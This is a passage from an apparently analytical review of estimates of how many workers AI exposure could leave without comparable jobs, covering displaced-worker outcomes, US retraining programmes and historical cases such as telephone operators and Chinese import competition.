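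The case for giving local density a quarter of the weight is less clear. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Bleakley and Lin in which workers displaced by plant closings were only 3.3% less likely to change occupation if the local labour market was about 2.7 times as dense. They also cite a study by Athey and colleagues in which density was among the best predictors of earnings losses in Sweden. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity and say that the components may not matter equally. Weights estimated from displaced workers' losses would be better.

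### Destinations that are exposed too

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that studies of exposure usually look at one job at a time and ignore whether a worker's alternatives are also at risk. Manning and Aguirre's index doesn't solve this problem, because transferability weights each destination by its size and projected growth but not by its AI exposure. BLS takes some account of AI in its projections, so exposure enters indirectly, but the projections have little effect on the score, as the example above showed.

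For example, the index raises general secretaries' transferability because they could become medical secretaries, an occupation BLS expects to grow. But medical secretaries are themselves among the 6.1 million vulnerable workers, and they have a higher exposure score (0.62) than general secretaries (0.59).

In the example, suppose the clerical job has an exposure of 0.5 and the care job 0.1, and each destination counts only for its unexposed share. The secretary's transferability then falls from 0.82 to 0.58. For a care worker whose similarities to the two jobs are reversed, it falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.09, so ignoring the exposure of destinations probably overstates transferability most for clerical workers. A discount for exposure would be crude, since exposure doesn't mean that a job will disappear, but leaving it out assumes that AI won't affect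 the destinations beyond what BLS already expects.

Manning and colleagues acknowledge in the Brookings summary that their evidence comes mostly from local job losses, where one firm closes and similar jobs remain elsewhere. They expect the index to be less informative if AI affects a whole cluster of related occupations at once, because the number of available jobs may then matter more than a worker's own characteristics.

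### Career routes for workers without degrees

Heck and colleagues, the Brookings and Opportunity@Work researchers who mapped careers in three tiers, do look at AI exposure in the jobs workers move to. They found that almost half of the routes from Gateway jobs to better-paid Destination jobs are highly exposed to AI.

This counts routes rather than people, and a highly exposed route may still be open. Heck and colleagues' closest estimate of the number of stranded workers is 3.5 million people without four-year degrees who are both highly exposed and low in adaptive capacity. They put this at 67% of all workers in that position, with or without degrees, which implies a total of about 5.2 million. Manning and Aguirre's figure is 6.1 million. The gap most likely comes from the exposure scores, since Heck and colleagues used Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude instead of the 2023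 ratings.

Heck and colleagues' better destinations also include some jobs that Manning and Aguirre consider vulnerable. For example, Heck and colleagues describe payroll and timekeeping clerks as a Destination occupation for people leaving customer service, but those clerks have an adaptive capacity of 0.15 in Manning and Aguirre's index, almost as low as that of general secretaries. A customer service representative who makes this move gains pay but may be no safer.

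Help based on the two studies would also go to different places. In Heck and colleagues' data, the share of workers without degrees who are in highly exposed Gateway jobs is highest in the Sun Belt (35.5% in Palm Bay, Florida) and lower in Midwestern cities such as Milwaukee (24%). Under Manning and Aguirre's index, help would go to the college towns and state capitals mentioned earlier. But the differences between places in their data are small, with vulnerable workers making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of employment in nine out of ten metropolitan areas.

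In testimony to the US Senate, Heck argued that AI can disrupt these routes even without displacing workers. If employers stop hiring customer service staff, current staff keep their jobs, but a cashier who would have moved into that work has to look elsewhere. An estimate based only on people in exposed jobs would leave out the cashier.

### McKinsey's 11 million

The largest American estimate comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice to companies on automation. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from its research arm, estimates that automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. Most of the adjustment would happen within occupations, but about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, might have to change occupation. That number ranges from 6 million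 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand.

Ramírez and colleagues then judge each possible move on four conditions: whether demand for the destination occupation is growing, how many of its skills the worker already has, whether her pay holds up, and how long any legally required credential takes to get. Moves fall into three classes:

- Direct: little or no retraining and no loss of pay.
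- Winding: more new skills to learn, or a pay cut.
- Unpaved: large skill gaps, lower wages or extra credentials.

Only about one in seven of the 11 million workers has a direct path, and almost half face an unpaved one. The number of stranded workers therefore depends on which paths count. If only direct paths count, about 9.4 million workers are stranded. If winding paths count too, about 5 million are. If all paths count, none are, because every worker in the model has some route to a growing occupation. The working definition requires comparable pay, so the number would be between 5 million and 9.4 million, depending on how many winding paths involve a large pay cut.

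About 85% of growing jobs require a credential, but Ramírez and colleagues distinguish legal requirements from employers' preferences, which employers can drop. A secretary needs a licence to become a nurse, but if she wants to become a paralegal, the obstacle is usually that law firms prefer applicants with an associate's degree.

McKinsey's total of 11 million isn't comparable with Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million, because it includes people affected by other kinds of automation. The shrinking jobs are mainly in office support, retail and transport. Truck drivers and cashiers, who have low scores for exposure to language models, may be in McKinsey's total but not in Manning and Aguirre's. Gioino (2026) reports in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* that people in low-paid jobs are 7.6 times more likely to have to change occupation than people in well-paid ones.

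Most of the 11 million would have to enter a different field, such as healthcare after retail. Gioino estimates that this would require about 770,000 such moves a year, 3.6 times the historical average. McKinsey offers the reassurance that about 788,000 workers a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage. But employers were short of staff for much of that period, and many of those workers presumably moved by choice, so their experience is a weak guide to what happens after a layoff. Gioino adds that about 76% of the growing jobs can't be done remotely, so some workers would also have to move house.

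### Egyptian job adverts

*Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* reports that only 24.4% of at-risk workers in Egypt have a viable move to a safer job, but the figure is actually a share of job adverts: 509 of 2,089 high-risk adverts collected from three recruitment sites in 2024. The share ranges from about 61% to 12% depending on how much skill overlap counts as enough, as discussed earlier.

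Adverts show whom employers want to hire rather than who already has a job. About 81% of the 9,978 adverts in the full sample are for professionals or managers, and fewer than 5% are for clerical workers. Around 30% of Egyptian employment is informal, and such jobs are unlikely to appear on job sites. The result could be accurate for office jobs in Cairo but far off for the Egyptian workforce as a whole.

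The Egyptian study's rule for a viable move is also generous because it sets no minimum for how much of the new job a worker's existing skills must cover. It requires only that she carry over at least half of the skills from her old job. In one of the study's model transitions, a data entry clerk becomes an administrative manager with five relevant skills and 35 to learn, so she starts with about one eighth of what the job requires. This move would score very poorly on McKinsey's measure, which is the share of the new job's skills that a worker already has. The study also sets no condition on pay or the number of vacancies.

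Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of moves that share at least three skills as 11,388 in one place and 65,643 in another. It also reports that no destination is reachable from more than 100 high-risk jobs, then lists administrative manager as reachable from 498. That list may use a looser rule, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the 24.4% figure is best treated as an illustration of the method.

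### Why the counts differ

| | Manning and Aguirre | Heck and colleagues | Ramírez and colleagues (McKinsey) | Egyptian study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 6.1 million vulnerable | 49% of routes highly exposed | 11 million must move; one in seven has a direct path | 24.4% have a viable move |
| What it counts | Workers in an occupation | Routes between occupations | Workers in shrinking occupations | Job adverts |
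| Threshold | Top quarter for exposure, bottom quarter for capacity | Top quarter for observed exposure | Direct path: little retraining, no pay cut | Three shared skills and half of old skills |
| Destinations allowed | All, weighted by size and growth | Better-paid jobs linked by past moves, pay and skills | Growing occupations | Any lower-risk advert |
| Time horizon | None | None | 2035 | None |

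Some results in the table are partly a matter of definition because they use quarters as cutoffs. Manning and Aguirre's study will always class about a quarter of workers as highly exposed, however capable AI becomes. If AI could do twice as much in every occupation, the ranking and the 6.1 million would stay the same. McKinsey's estimate changes with the pace of adoption, which makes it more useful for planning but adds another uncertain assumption.

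The choice of exposure score affects which workers are counted as at risk, as well as how many. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5, compared with 4.7% under the 2023 ratings. Most of the proportional drop comes from adjusting the scores to match the use of Claude, whose users are disproportionately well paid. A retraining programme using the adjusted scores would spend more of its budget on higher earners.

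Two totals can therefore be close by accident. McKinsey's model has about 5 million workers with unpaved paths, which is close to Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million, but McKinsey's group includes people leaving shops and warehouses, while Manning and Aguirre's is almost entirely clerical. The 57-year-old secretary probably belongs to both groups. Manning and Aguirre count her while she still has her job, whereas McKinsey would count her only if demand for secretaries fell enough to force some of them out.

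### No one has checked the counts against displaced workers

No published study appears to have tested any of these estimates against what later happened to people who lost their jobs. Manning and Aguirre write that a strong measure of displacement risk "remains elusive". Ramírez and colleagues describe their figures as model outputs, not measurements. The Egyptian adverts don't track workers over time. Equitable Growth argues that nobody can know whether exposure estimates are correct until there is evidence to compare them with. The payroll studies now provide some of that evidence, but they show who is employed in exposed occupations, not where displaced workers went.

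The LinkedIn study by Carpanelli and colleagues comes closest to a test, but it covers workers in general and found very small differences.

Manning and Aguirre give office and administrative workers an average adaptive capacity of 0.36, compared with 0.73 for professionals and managers. In a rough comparison using BLS's displacement survey, displaced office workers had an unusually high unemployment rate, as expected from the index, but their re-employment rate was close to average.

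To test the index properly, researchers would need to build it from data up to, for example, 2015, then check whether displaced workers from low-scoring occupations were less likely to find work at comparable pay over the next few years. They would also have to show that the index predicts this better than age and previous pay alone. They should test each component separately in the same way, since savings may predict how long people search while transferability predicts what they earn.

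McKinsey's earlier forecast may be the easiest to check. Gioino notes that in 2023 the firm expected 12 million Americans to change occupation by 2030, which she describes as close to the new figure. The new deadline is five years later, so the expected pace has fallen from roughly 1.7 million moves a year to 1.2 million. At an even pace, about 5 million of the original 12 million moves should already have happened. To check whether they have, researchers would have to separate them from ordinary job changes and from false ones created by survey coding errors.

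## What happened to people who lost exposed jobs or retrained

Most people in the counts of vulnerable workers still have their jobs. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 look at people who lost jobs in exposed occupations, or who went through a government retraining programme. The evidence is early and has many gaps. American employers were hiring very little for much of this period, so a long job search in an exposed occupation may have nothing to do with AI.

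### Job losers since 2025

The most direct evidence is an October analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei, reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. It uses the BLS displacement survey to cover more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after the loss. Those aged 35 and over took roughly five extra weeks to return to full-time work, and younger people took roughly three.

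Mei considers these effects similar in size to those of earlier technologies. An April Goldman study, described by Fortune (2026), followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations and found that people displaced from technology-disrupted occupations also took about a month longer to find work. That study chose occupations in which technology had already cut employment. The October analysis chose them by exposure, so it includes people from jobs that AI may not have affected. An equally large delay in this more loosely chosen group is a little surprising. Either AI is already slowing these workers' job searches a great deal, or something else about their occupations is.

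The figure for unemployment after a year is the weaker of the two main results. BLS interviewed people in January 2026, so only those who lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 had lost them a full year earlier. The estimate must therefore depend on rather few people, or on an assumption about how the others will fare. Even the full sample is small. Fifteen thousand people over ten years is about 1,500 a year, and if a quarter of them came from exposed jobs, that leaves about 375 for 2025. Even if Goldman could have observed all of them a year after they lost their jobs, a 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

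Unemployment is also a misleading measure because it counts only people who are still looking for work. The table compares two groups of long-tenured displaced workers in the January 2026 survey.

| Status in January 2026 | All occupations | Office and administrative | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 66.1% | 63.9% | −2.2 |
| Unemployed | 18.3% | 29.5% | +11.2 |
| Not looking for work | 15.7% | 6.6% | −9.1 |

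The office workers' unemployment rate was 11 points higher, close to Goldman's 10-point gap, but 9 of those points arose because few of the office workers had stopped looking for work. If Goldman's exposed workers behaved the same way, much of Goldman's gap could come from people who kept searching when others in their position would have retired or given up.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) that 21.7% of displaced women were unemployed, compared with 15.1% of displaced men, but the two groups' re-employment rates differed by only 4 points.

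Nobody knows how many of Goldman's exposed workers lost their jobs to AI, because the survey has no question about it. The usual alternative is to rely on employers' statements. Lichtenberg cites a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers blamed AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of the total. But an employer may find it easier to blame AI than poor sales, and not every announced cut is a layoff.

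The survey also leaves out some of the people whom AI may have hurt most. It covers only wage and salary jobs, so it omits freelance translators and copywriters whose clients switched to chatbots, as well as graduates whom nobody hired. The shorter delays of younger workers, which Mei calls encouraging, may partly reflect who was hired in the first place. Payroll records show that employers have been hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, so those who had such a job to lose in 2025 may have been unusually strong candidates.

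### Separating AI from a slow market

Displaced workers did worse in this period whatever their occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 19.3% of all workers displaced from 2023 through 2025, including those who had held the job for less than three years, were unemployed in January 2026, up from 16.4% in the previous survey. The share with jobs barely changed, at 67.6%. Among long-tenured workers who moved from one full-time job to another, the share earning at least as much as before fell from about 62% to 49%. Part of that fall is probably because pay rose so fast in 2021 to 2023 that an ordinary new job often matched the old wage in dollars.

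The Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026) describes a depressed hiring rate, with employed people staying in their jobs and others struggling to find work. Goldman expects these conditions to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

Mei compared exposed workers with other displaced workers, so a slump in office hiring could explain the extra month, but a slump that hit everyone equally could not. Fortune (2026) reports that two groups of economists published analyses with conflicting implications on the same day in May 2026. The New York Fed found little link between AI exposure and falling job adverts, and that adverts for highly exposed roles had begun to drop before ChatGPT. Goldman found that the mismatch between job seekers and vacancies had fallen below its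 pre-pandemic level. If office employers were already cutting back in 2022, perhaps after hiring too many people in the pandemic, a secretary who lost her job in 2025 would have had a long search with or without AI.

Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, come closer to separating the two. They scored each person in the monthly household survey on their occupation's exposure to AI and their industry's adoption of it, measured by the share of job adverts that ask for AI skills. Workers with high scores on both have lower unemployment than others because they lose their jobs less often. Once unemployed, they take longer to find work, which Ahn and Carollo think is because skilled jobs involve longer searches. Some of the extra month Goldman found may therefore be a long-standing feature of these occupations.

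The steeper fall in these workers' job-finding rate since chatbots appeared came with little relative change in job loss. The model that Ahn and Carollo use to turn these rates into unemployment is simple:

unemployment rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

The table applies it to an invented occupation in which 1% of workers lose their jobs each month, and shows what the job-finding rate would mean for each worker who loses a job.

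| Chance of finding a job each month | Average search | Still unemployed after a year | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 3% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 5 months | 7% | 4.8% |
| 15.5% | 6.5 months | 13% | 6.1% |

If the monthly chance of finding a job falls from 25% to 20%, the unemployment rate rises by a point, even though nobody is more likely to lose a job. The average search lasts a month longer, as in Goldman's data, but the share still unemployed after a year rises by only 4 points. For that share to rise by 10 points, the average search would have to last two and a half months longer.

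Goldman's two figures therefore don't fit together if every exposed worker has the same chance of finding a job each month. They could fit if the extra month describes only people who have already found work, or if some people found a job and lost it again. They could also fit if most exposed workers find jobs almost as quickly as anyone else and a minority get stuck. A government would want to identify that minority, who would face a much longer delay than the one-month average.

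To allow for the slow market, Ahn and Carollo estimated each person's chance of finding work while controlling for industry, month, and the number of vacancies per job seeker. The spread between people's chances has widened since the end of 2022, and the AI scores account for most of the increase. This is better evidence for an effect of AI than a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed workers, but it is not conclusive, because the scores may again reflect weaker demand for graduates or remote staff.

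Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that all this has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain in normal times, by about 0.2 percentage points. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly 340,000 people. Manning and Aguirre call far more workers vulnerable, 6.1 million, but most of them still have jobs. Ahn and Carollo also see recent signs that job finding is recovering among exposed workers, and suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about what AI can do. If so, some of the delay in finding work came from employers who postponed hiring until they knew more, and it may fade.

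Their job-finding rates cover all unemployed people, including those who quit, so they don't measure displaced workers in particular. New graduates with no previous job have no occupation to score. The rates also count every new job equally, so a secretary who becomes a cashier raises them as much as one who becomes a paralegal.

### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres are a good place to study where displaced workers go, because chatbots can already do much of the work. *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*, an item on the investor site Webull, gives the bank's estimates that call-centre employment is 39% below trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026), reports a much smaller fall, with worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

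Part of the difference is that a fall below trend includes growth that never happened. Suppose an industry had 100 workers, had been growing by 5% a year, and has 95 workers four years later. Its trend would have taken it to about 122 workers, so it is 5% below its peak but 22% below its trend. The jobs between 100 and 122 were never created, so nobody lost them. The American figure may also include work that companies moved to cheaper countries, which would lower employment in the United States but not worldwide.

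In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who move to new jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Task similarity would predict these moves, but many of the new jobs are also exposed to AI. A worker who takes a large pay cut to enter another shrinking office job would count as stranded even if she was out of work only briefly.

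The figures don't separate people whose employers cut their jobs from people who quit. Call centres have high turnover in ordinary times, and a worker who quits after a year to take a shop job was not displaced by AI. Telling the two groups apart would require data on where people who left the same centres before 2023 went. If half of them also went to sales and office work for less pay, chatbots would have changed how many people leave but not where they go. Firms like Revelio Labs also rely largely on online career profiles, which many low-paid workers don't keep and people who stop working may never update.

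### When another exposed job is a good outcome

Lichtenberg's article says that the older exposed workers in Goldman's analysis eventually find jobs that are also AI-exposed. We should expect a high share of such moves even if AI had no effect, so they don't by themselves show that workers are trapped. According to the corrected survey data of Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues, about 45% of people hired from unemployment return to their old occupation, which has the same exposure score by definition. If half of the others move to an occupation with a similar score, about 73% of all workers displaced from exposed jobs would end up in exposed jobs.

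Some workers who move from one exposed occupation to another will be much better off than others. In the Brazilian records that Cazzaniga and colleagues used, of every 100 graduates who left an exposed, low-complementarity occupation for a different one, about 90 went to another exposed occupation, including 40 who went to jobs that the IMF's index classes as complementary. A study that reported only the exposure of the new job would put a clerk who became a manager in the same category as a clerk who became a telemarketer.

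Ahn and Carollo find that workers in exposed jobs have low unemployment. Before chatbots arrived, their pay was also growing faster than other people's, though that advantage has since shrunk. Among people who change jobs, those with high exposure still get larger pay rises, while those in industries that have adopted more AI get smaller ones. This suggests that an exposed occupation is a better destination where employers haven't yet used AI much, so the benefit may not last as adoption spreads. Most people who change jobs without becoming unemployed in between do so by choice, so displaced workers can't count on the same raises.

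Whether a move to an exposed job succeeded depends on what the job pays and whether the occupation is growing. A programmer who becomes a data scientist moves between exposed occupations, into one that BLS expects to grow quickly. A data entry keyer who becomes a customer service representative also does so, but BLS expects her new occupation to shrink. The keyer may still have gained from the move, since data entry is shrinking much faster, but she could easily be displaced again. Goldman's exposure comparison can't distinguish these two moves.

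### What federal retraining achieved

Retraining is supposed to widen the range of occupations that workers can move into. In the United States, most public money for it comes through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which pays for job-search help and, for a minority of participants, courses. About 200,000 people a year get training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each, which is not enough to pay for a degree.

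Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programmes, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5% of participants received any training. Where records were good enough to tell, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

They measured success with a "Retrainability Index" from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. Half of the index is the change in a participant's pay, a quarter is the change in how much routine mental work her job involves, and a quarter is the change in routine manual work. Less routine work raises the score, since computers and robots have mostly taken over routine tasks. Suppose one secretary returns to secretarial work at better pay and scores 0.2 on pay and 0 on both task components. Another moves to less routine work at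 her old pay and scores 0 on pay and 0.2 on both task components. Both have an index of 0.10, though only the second has moved away from automation.

Nearly all of the gain was in pay. The average score was 0.11 on pay and 0.01 on each of the task components, and the average index was 0.05. Even the pay gain may not be due to the programme, because people often enter such programmes after an employer has cut their hours or let them go, and their pay would probably have recovered somewhat without help. Jacobs and Canedy call this "catch-up" and think it explains much of the result.

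The index probably leaves out the people who did worst. It requires pay and occupation both before and after the programme, so it drops anyone who gave up or left without finding work. Jacobs and Canedy say this almost certainly makes the results look too good, and may understate how much less successful older participants were. Their summary of the index covers only 22,972 periods, which would be about 1% of what they describe as a 10% sample of the records.

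The researchers considered measuring exposure to AI instead of routine work, but rejected it for three reasons. An exposure score doesn't show whether AI is replacing or complementing a worker, and high scores often go with rising pay. Exposed jobs are concentrated in well-paid sectors where WIOA programs rarely place people. And before 2023, AI had barely affected employment.

The point about timing is convincing for a study of 2017 to 2023. The point about replacement is fair too, but measuring routine work has a similar weakness, as Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge. Someone who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI and still count as a success. The argument about well-paid sectors is the weakest because it leaves out clerical work. General secretaries are highly exposed on the 2023 scores but not well paid, and they are the kind of worker a retraining programme might hope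 to help.

In a New York Fed paper, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) did use AI exposure with records from the same federal programmes. They studied more than 1.6 million periods of job training between 2012 and 2023, comparing trainees' earnings before and after training with those of similar participants who had received only help with their job search. Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained from training, but their earnings gains were about 25% smaller than those of trainees from less exposed occupations.

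Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. Jacobs and Canedy describe this as a wage penalty, but the trainees still gained. Where general training would add $1,000, training for AI-intensive work would add $710. Hyman and colleagues also estimate that between 25% and 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them for more AI-intensive work end up better paid.

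This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether displaced workers can move to AI-complementary jobs. Some can, but doing so has not been their best option. A job can be AI-intensive without AI raising the value of the person in it, so AI-intensive jobs are only a rough proxy for AI-complementary ones. Nearly all of the training also took place before ChatGPT, when fewer jobs were built around AI and employers were short of staff for several years. The comparison with other participants accounts for general swings in hiring, but it can't show how well a trainee would do in 2026, when employers are hiring few beginners in exposed occupations.

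It is also hard to know how much of the gain came from the training. Jacobs and Canedy's review of earlier research cites randomised trials, which assign people to training by lottery, that found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. Hyman and colleagues matched trainees with similar people who didn't train, but matching can't account for differences missing from the records, such as childcare, savings or determination. People able to spend months on a course may have been heading for better jobs anyway. The comparison between exposed and less exposed trainees is more reliable, because both groups chose to train and the bias should partly cancel. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the finding that exposed workers benefit somewhat less than others, but only weakly supports the size of the gain from training.

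Apprenticeships had the highest success rate in Jacobs and Canedy's data, but they made up only about 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24. Apprentices start with an employer who has agreed to take them on, so they avoid the problem newly trained paralegals face when law firms prefer people with experience. But employers presumably choose the applicants most likely to do well, so if the government paid for ten times as many apprenticeships, the new apprentices might do less well than the current ones.

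Besides training, wage insurance can help displaced workers by paying them part of the difference when they take a job with lower pay. Jacobs and Canedy cite research finding that it got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings over the long term. A secretary who took a receptionist's job at 20% less would still have a worse job, but the insurance would replace part of her lost pay. The scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, so a secretary displaced by software would not have qualified.

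## How quickly workers adjusted to earlier shocks

The data on people who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 cover less than two years, which is too short to show whether their pay recovers. Economists have followed workers for much longer after earlier shocks, such as factory closures, the dial telephone and cheap imports from China. Three clocks matter in these cases:

- Decline: how long an occupation or industry takes to shrink.
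- Recovery: how long a displaced worker takes to get back to what she would otherwise have earned.
- Rebalancing: how long the workforce takes to shift into other work, largely because older people retire and young people take different jobs.

A workforce can rebalance without any displaced worker recovering. Suppose 100 secretaries lose their jobs at 57 and never work again, while the young people who would have replaced them become nursing assistants. Ten years later, the employment rate is back to normal because the secretaries would have retired by then anyway.

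### Mass layoffs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) provides the classic estimate of recovery. It uses Pennsylvania administrative records from the 1970s and 1980s to compare long-serving workers who left struggling firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. Those who left lost about 25% of their annual earnings over the long term. The losses began before they left and were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

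Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to estimate how much pay American men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting later years at 5% a year. The loss equaled 1.4 years of their old pay if they lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. At a general secretary's median pay of $46,290, those losses would be about $65,000 and $130,000.

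Both studies covered only people who had been with their employer for several years, and someone who has held a job for six months has less to lose. The employers were also laying off many people at once, often in the same town. A secretary may therefore lose less if her employer abolishes only her post, unless other offices are cutting similar posts.

Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age, but most later research has found a stronger link. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Gathmann and colleagues in which workers aged 51 to 65 still had employment losses of 3.4 percentage points four years after mass layoffs, while those under 50 had almost none. They also cite Couch and Placzek, who found that older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger workers.

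### When the old occupation asks for new skills

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attributed about 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to changes in occupations' requirements, mainly towards computer and software skills. They measured these changes using online job adverts. A displaced worker may lack the skills that new jobs in her old occupation require, so she moves to an occupation where her existing skills still count but the pay is lower.

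For example, a secretary who loses her job after twenty years of using the same office system may find that every secretarial job advertised requires one she doesn't know. Her employer might have trained her if she had stayed. Now she has to compete with people who already know the software, and she may settle for a lower-paid job as a receptionist.

Similarity scores can understate how hard it is for a displaced worker to return to her own occupation, because they assume it is the easiest one for her to enter. A score built from average task profiles puts a displaced secretary at a distance of zero from other secretarial jobs, although the vacancies may describe quite different work from the job she lost. AI could quickly widen that difference if employers start to expect applicants to know how to use it.

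### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The clearest case of one technology removing one occupation is telephone operation. Until the 1920s, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most were young women, and the work made up about 4% of jobs held by young, white, American-born women. AT&T, which ran most of the network and was the country's largest employer, then began replacing operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

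Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch to dial telephone service. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Because cities switched at different times, the researchers could compare those that had switched with similar ones that hadn't.

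Telephone operator jobs declined suddenly in each city but slowly across the country. When a city switched to dial, the physical changeover took a few minutes, and the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Across the Bell system, AT&T's network, 32% of telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last exchange didn't switch until 1978.

To follow the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to identify women who had changed their names when they married. They used a public genealogy website, where descendants had linked their relatives' census records, and traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

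At the later census, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Operators who had been over 25 at the earlier census were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Those who still worked ended up in occupations with about 5% lower typical pay because of the switch. Very few found other work in the telephone industry or on a private switchboard, although those were the most similar jobs.

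The comparison covers ten years, and a city could switch at any point during that time. An operator whose exchange switched in 1921 had nine years to recover before the 1930 census, while one whose exchange switched in 1929 had only a few months. The estimates therefore average over women at different stages of recovery and can't show whether losses faded. Many women left paid work in their twenties anyway, which limits the measured effect.

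Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate didn't fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower pay. Newspaper adverts for typists and waitresses rose by about 20% after a city switched, which suggests that demand for these workers grew, not just the supply. The workforce rebalanced within a decade or so. But young women's employment did fall in cities where manufacturing dominated or where the Great Depression was most severe.

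Turnover made the adjustment easier. Operators left at a rate of up to 40% a year. At that rate, if all were equally likely to leave, an exchange that stopped replacing them would have lost 64% of its staff in two years without dismissing anyone. Preparing an exchange for dial took two or three years, which gave companies time to plan and young women time to choose other careers. The change harmed the women who had stayed longest and meant to make a career of the work.

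### Occupations that shrink over decades

Most occupations shrink more slowly than telephone operation did in any one city. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used records of the whole Swedish population to follow people from 1985 to 2013. Their main sample was aged 25 to 36 at the start. They counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s, a threshold equivalent to about 1% a year over thirty years.

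The researchers used American figures because these divide occupations more finely, separating typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Occupations that shrank in America also tended to shrink in Sweden. The researchers then compared people in declining occupations with others of the same sex and similar age, education, pay and location.

Over 28 years, workers who started in declining occupations earned 2% to 5% less than similar workers. They also worked two to six months less, out of an average of 23 years. The losses were larger during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s. Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8% to 11% of their earnings, perhaps because they were the first to lose their jobs and found it hardest to enter other occupations.

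Edin and colleagues say that these losses are generally smaller than those from mass layoffs. Without discounting, they total between 1 and 2.2 years of workers' starting pay. Davis and von Wachter report similar figures, but they discount later years. The same discounting would reduce the losses to between 0.5 and 1.2 years' pay if they were spread evenly over the 28 years. Because the losses built up late, the comparable figure is lower still.

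The Swedish average also includes people who never lost a job. If one worker in five lost a quarter of her earnings and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 5%. The Swedish result is therefore compatible with heavy losses for a minority and doesn't mean that displaced workers recovered easily.

When an occupation declines slowly, workers have time to leave it. By 2013, more than 70% of the whole sample had left the occupation they held in 1985 or had stopped working. Workers in declining occupations were about 11 percentage points less likely to stay in their occupation than similar workers in other occupations. Employers could also hire fewer beginners and let people retire. Middle-aged workers in declining occupations retired slightly earlier.

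Sweden had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining, which may have kept the losses down. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in American data, though the estimates were less precise. A more serious limit for predicting older workers' outcomes is that everyone in the main sample was under 37 when the decline began. A 57-year-old secretary has perhaps ten years left to change occupation and recover.

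### Imports from China: places recovered, many workers did not

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports put many American factories out of business. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses employment records from 2000 to 2019 to study both the places and the workers affected. It compares commuting zones, areas where people live and work, by how much import competition their industries faced.

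The table gives the effects, by 2010 and by 2019, of being one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports. The first three rows are in jobs per 100 people who were of working age in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people in work | −1.4 | −1.0 |

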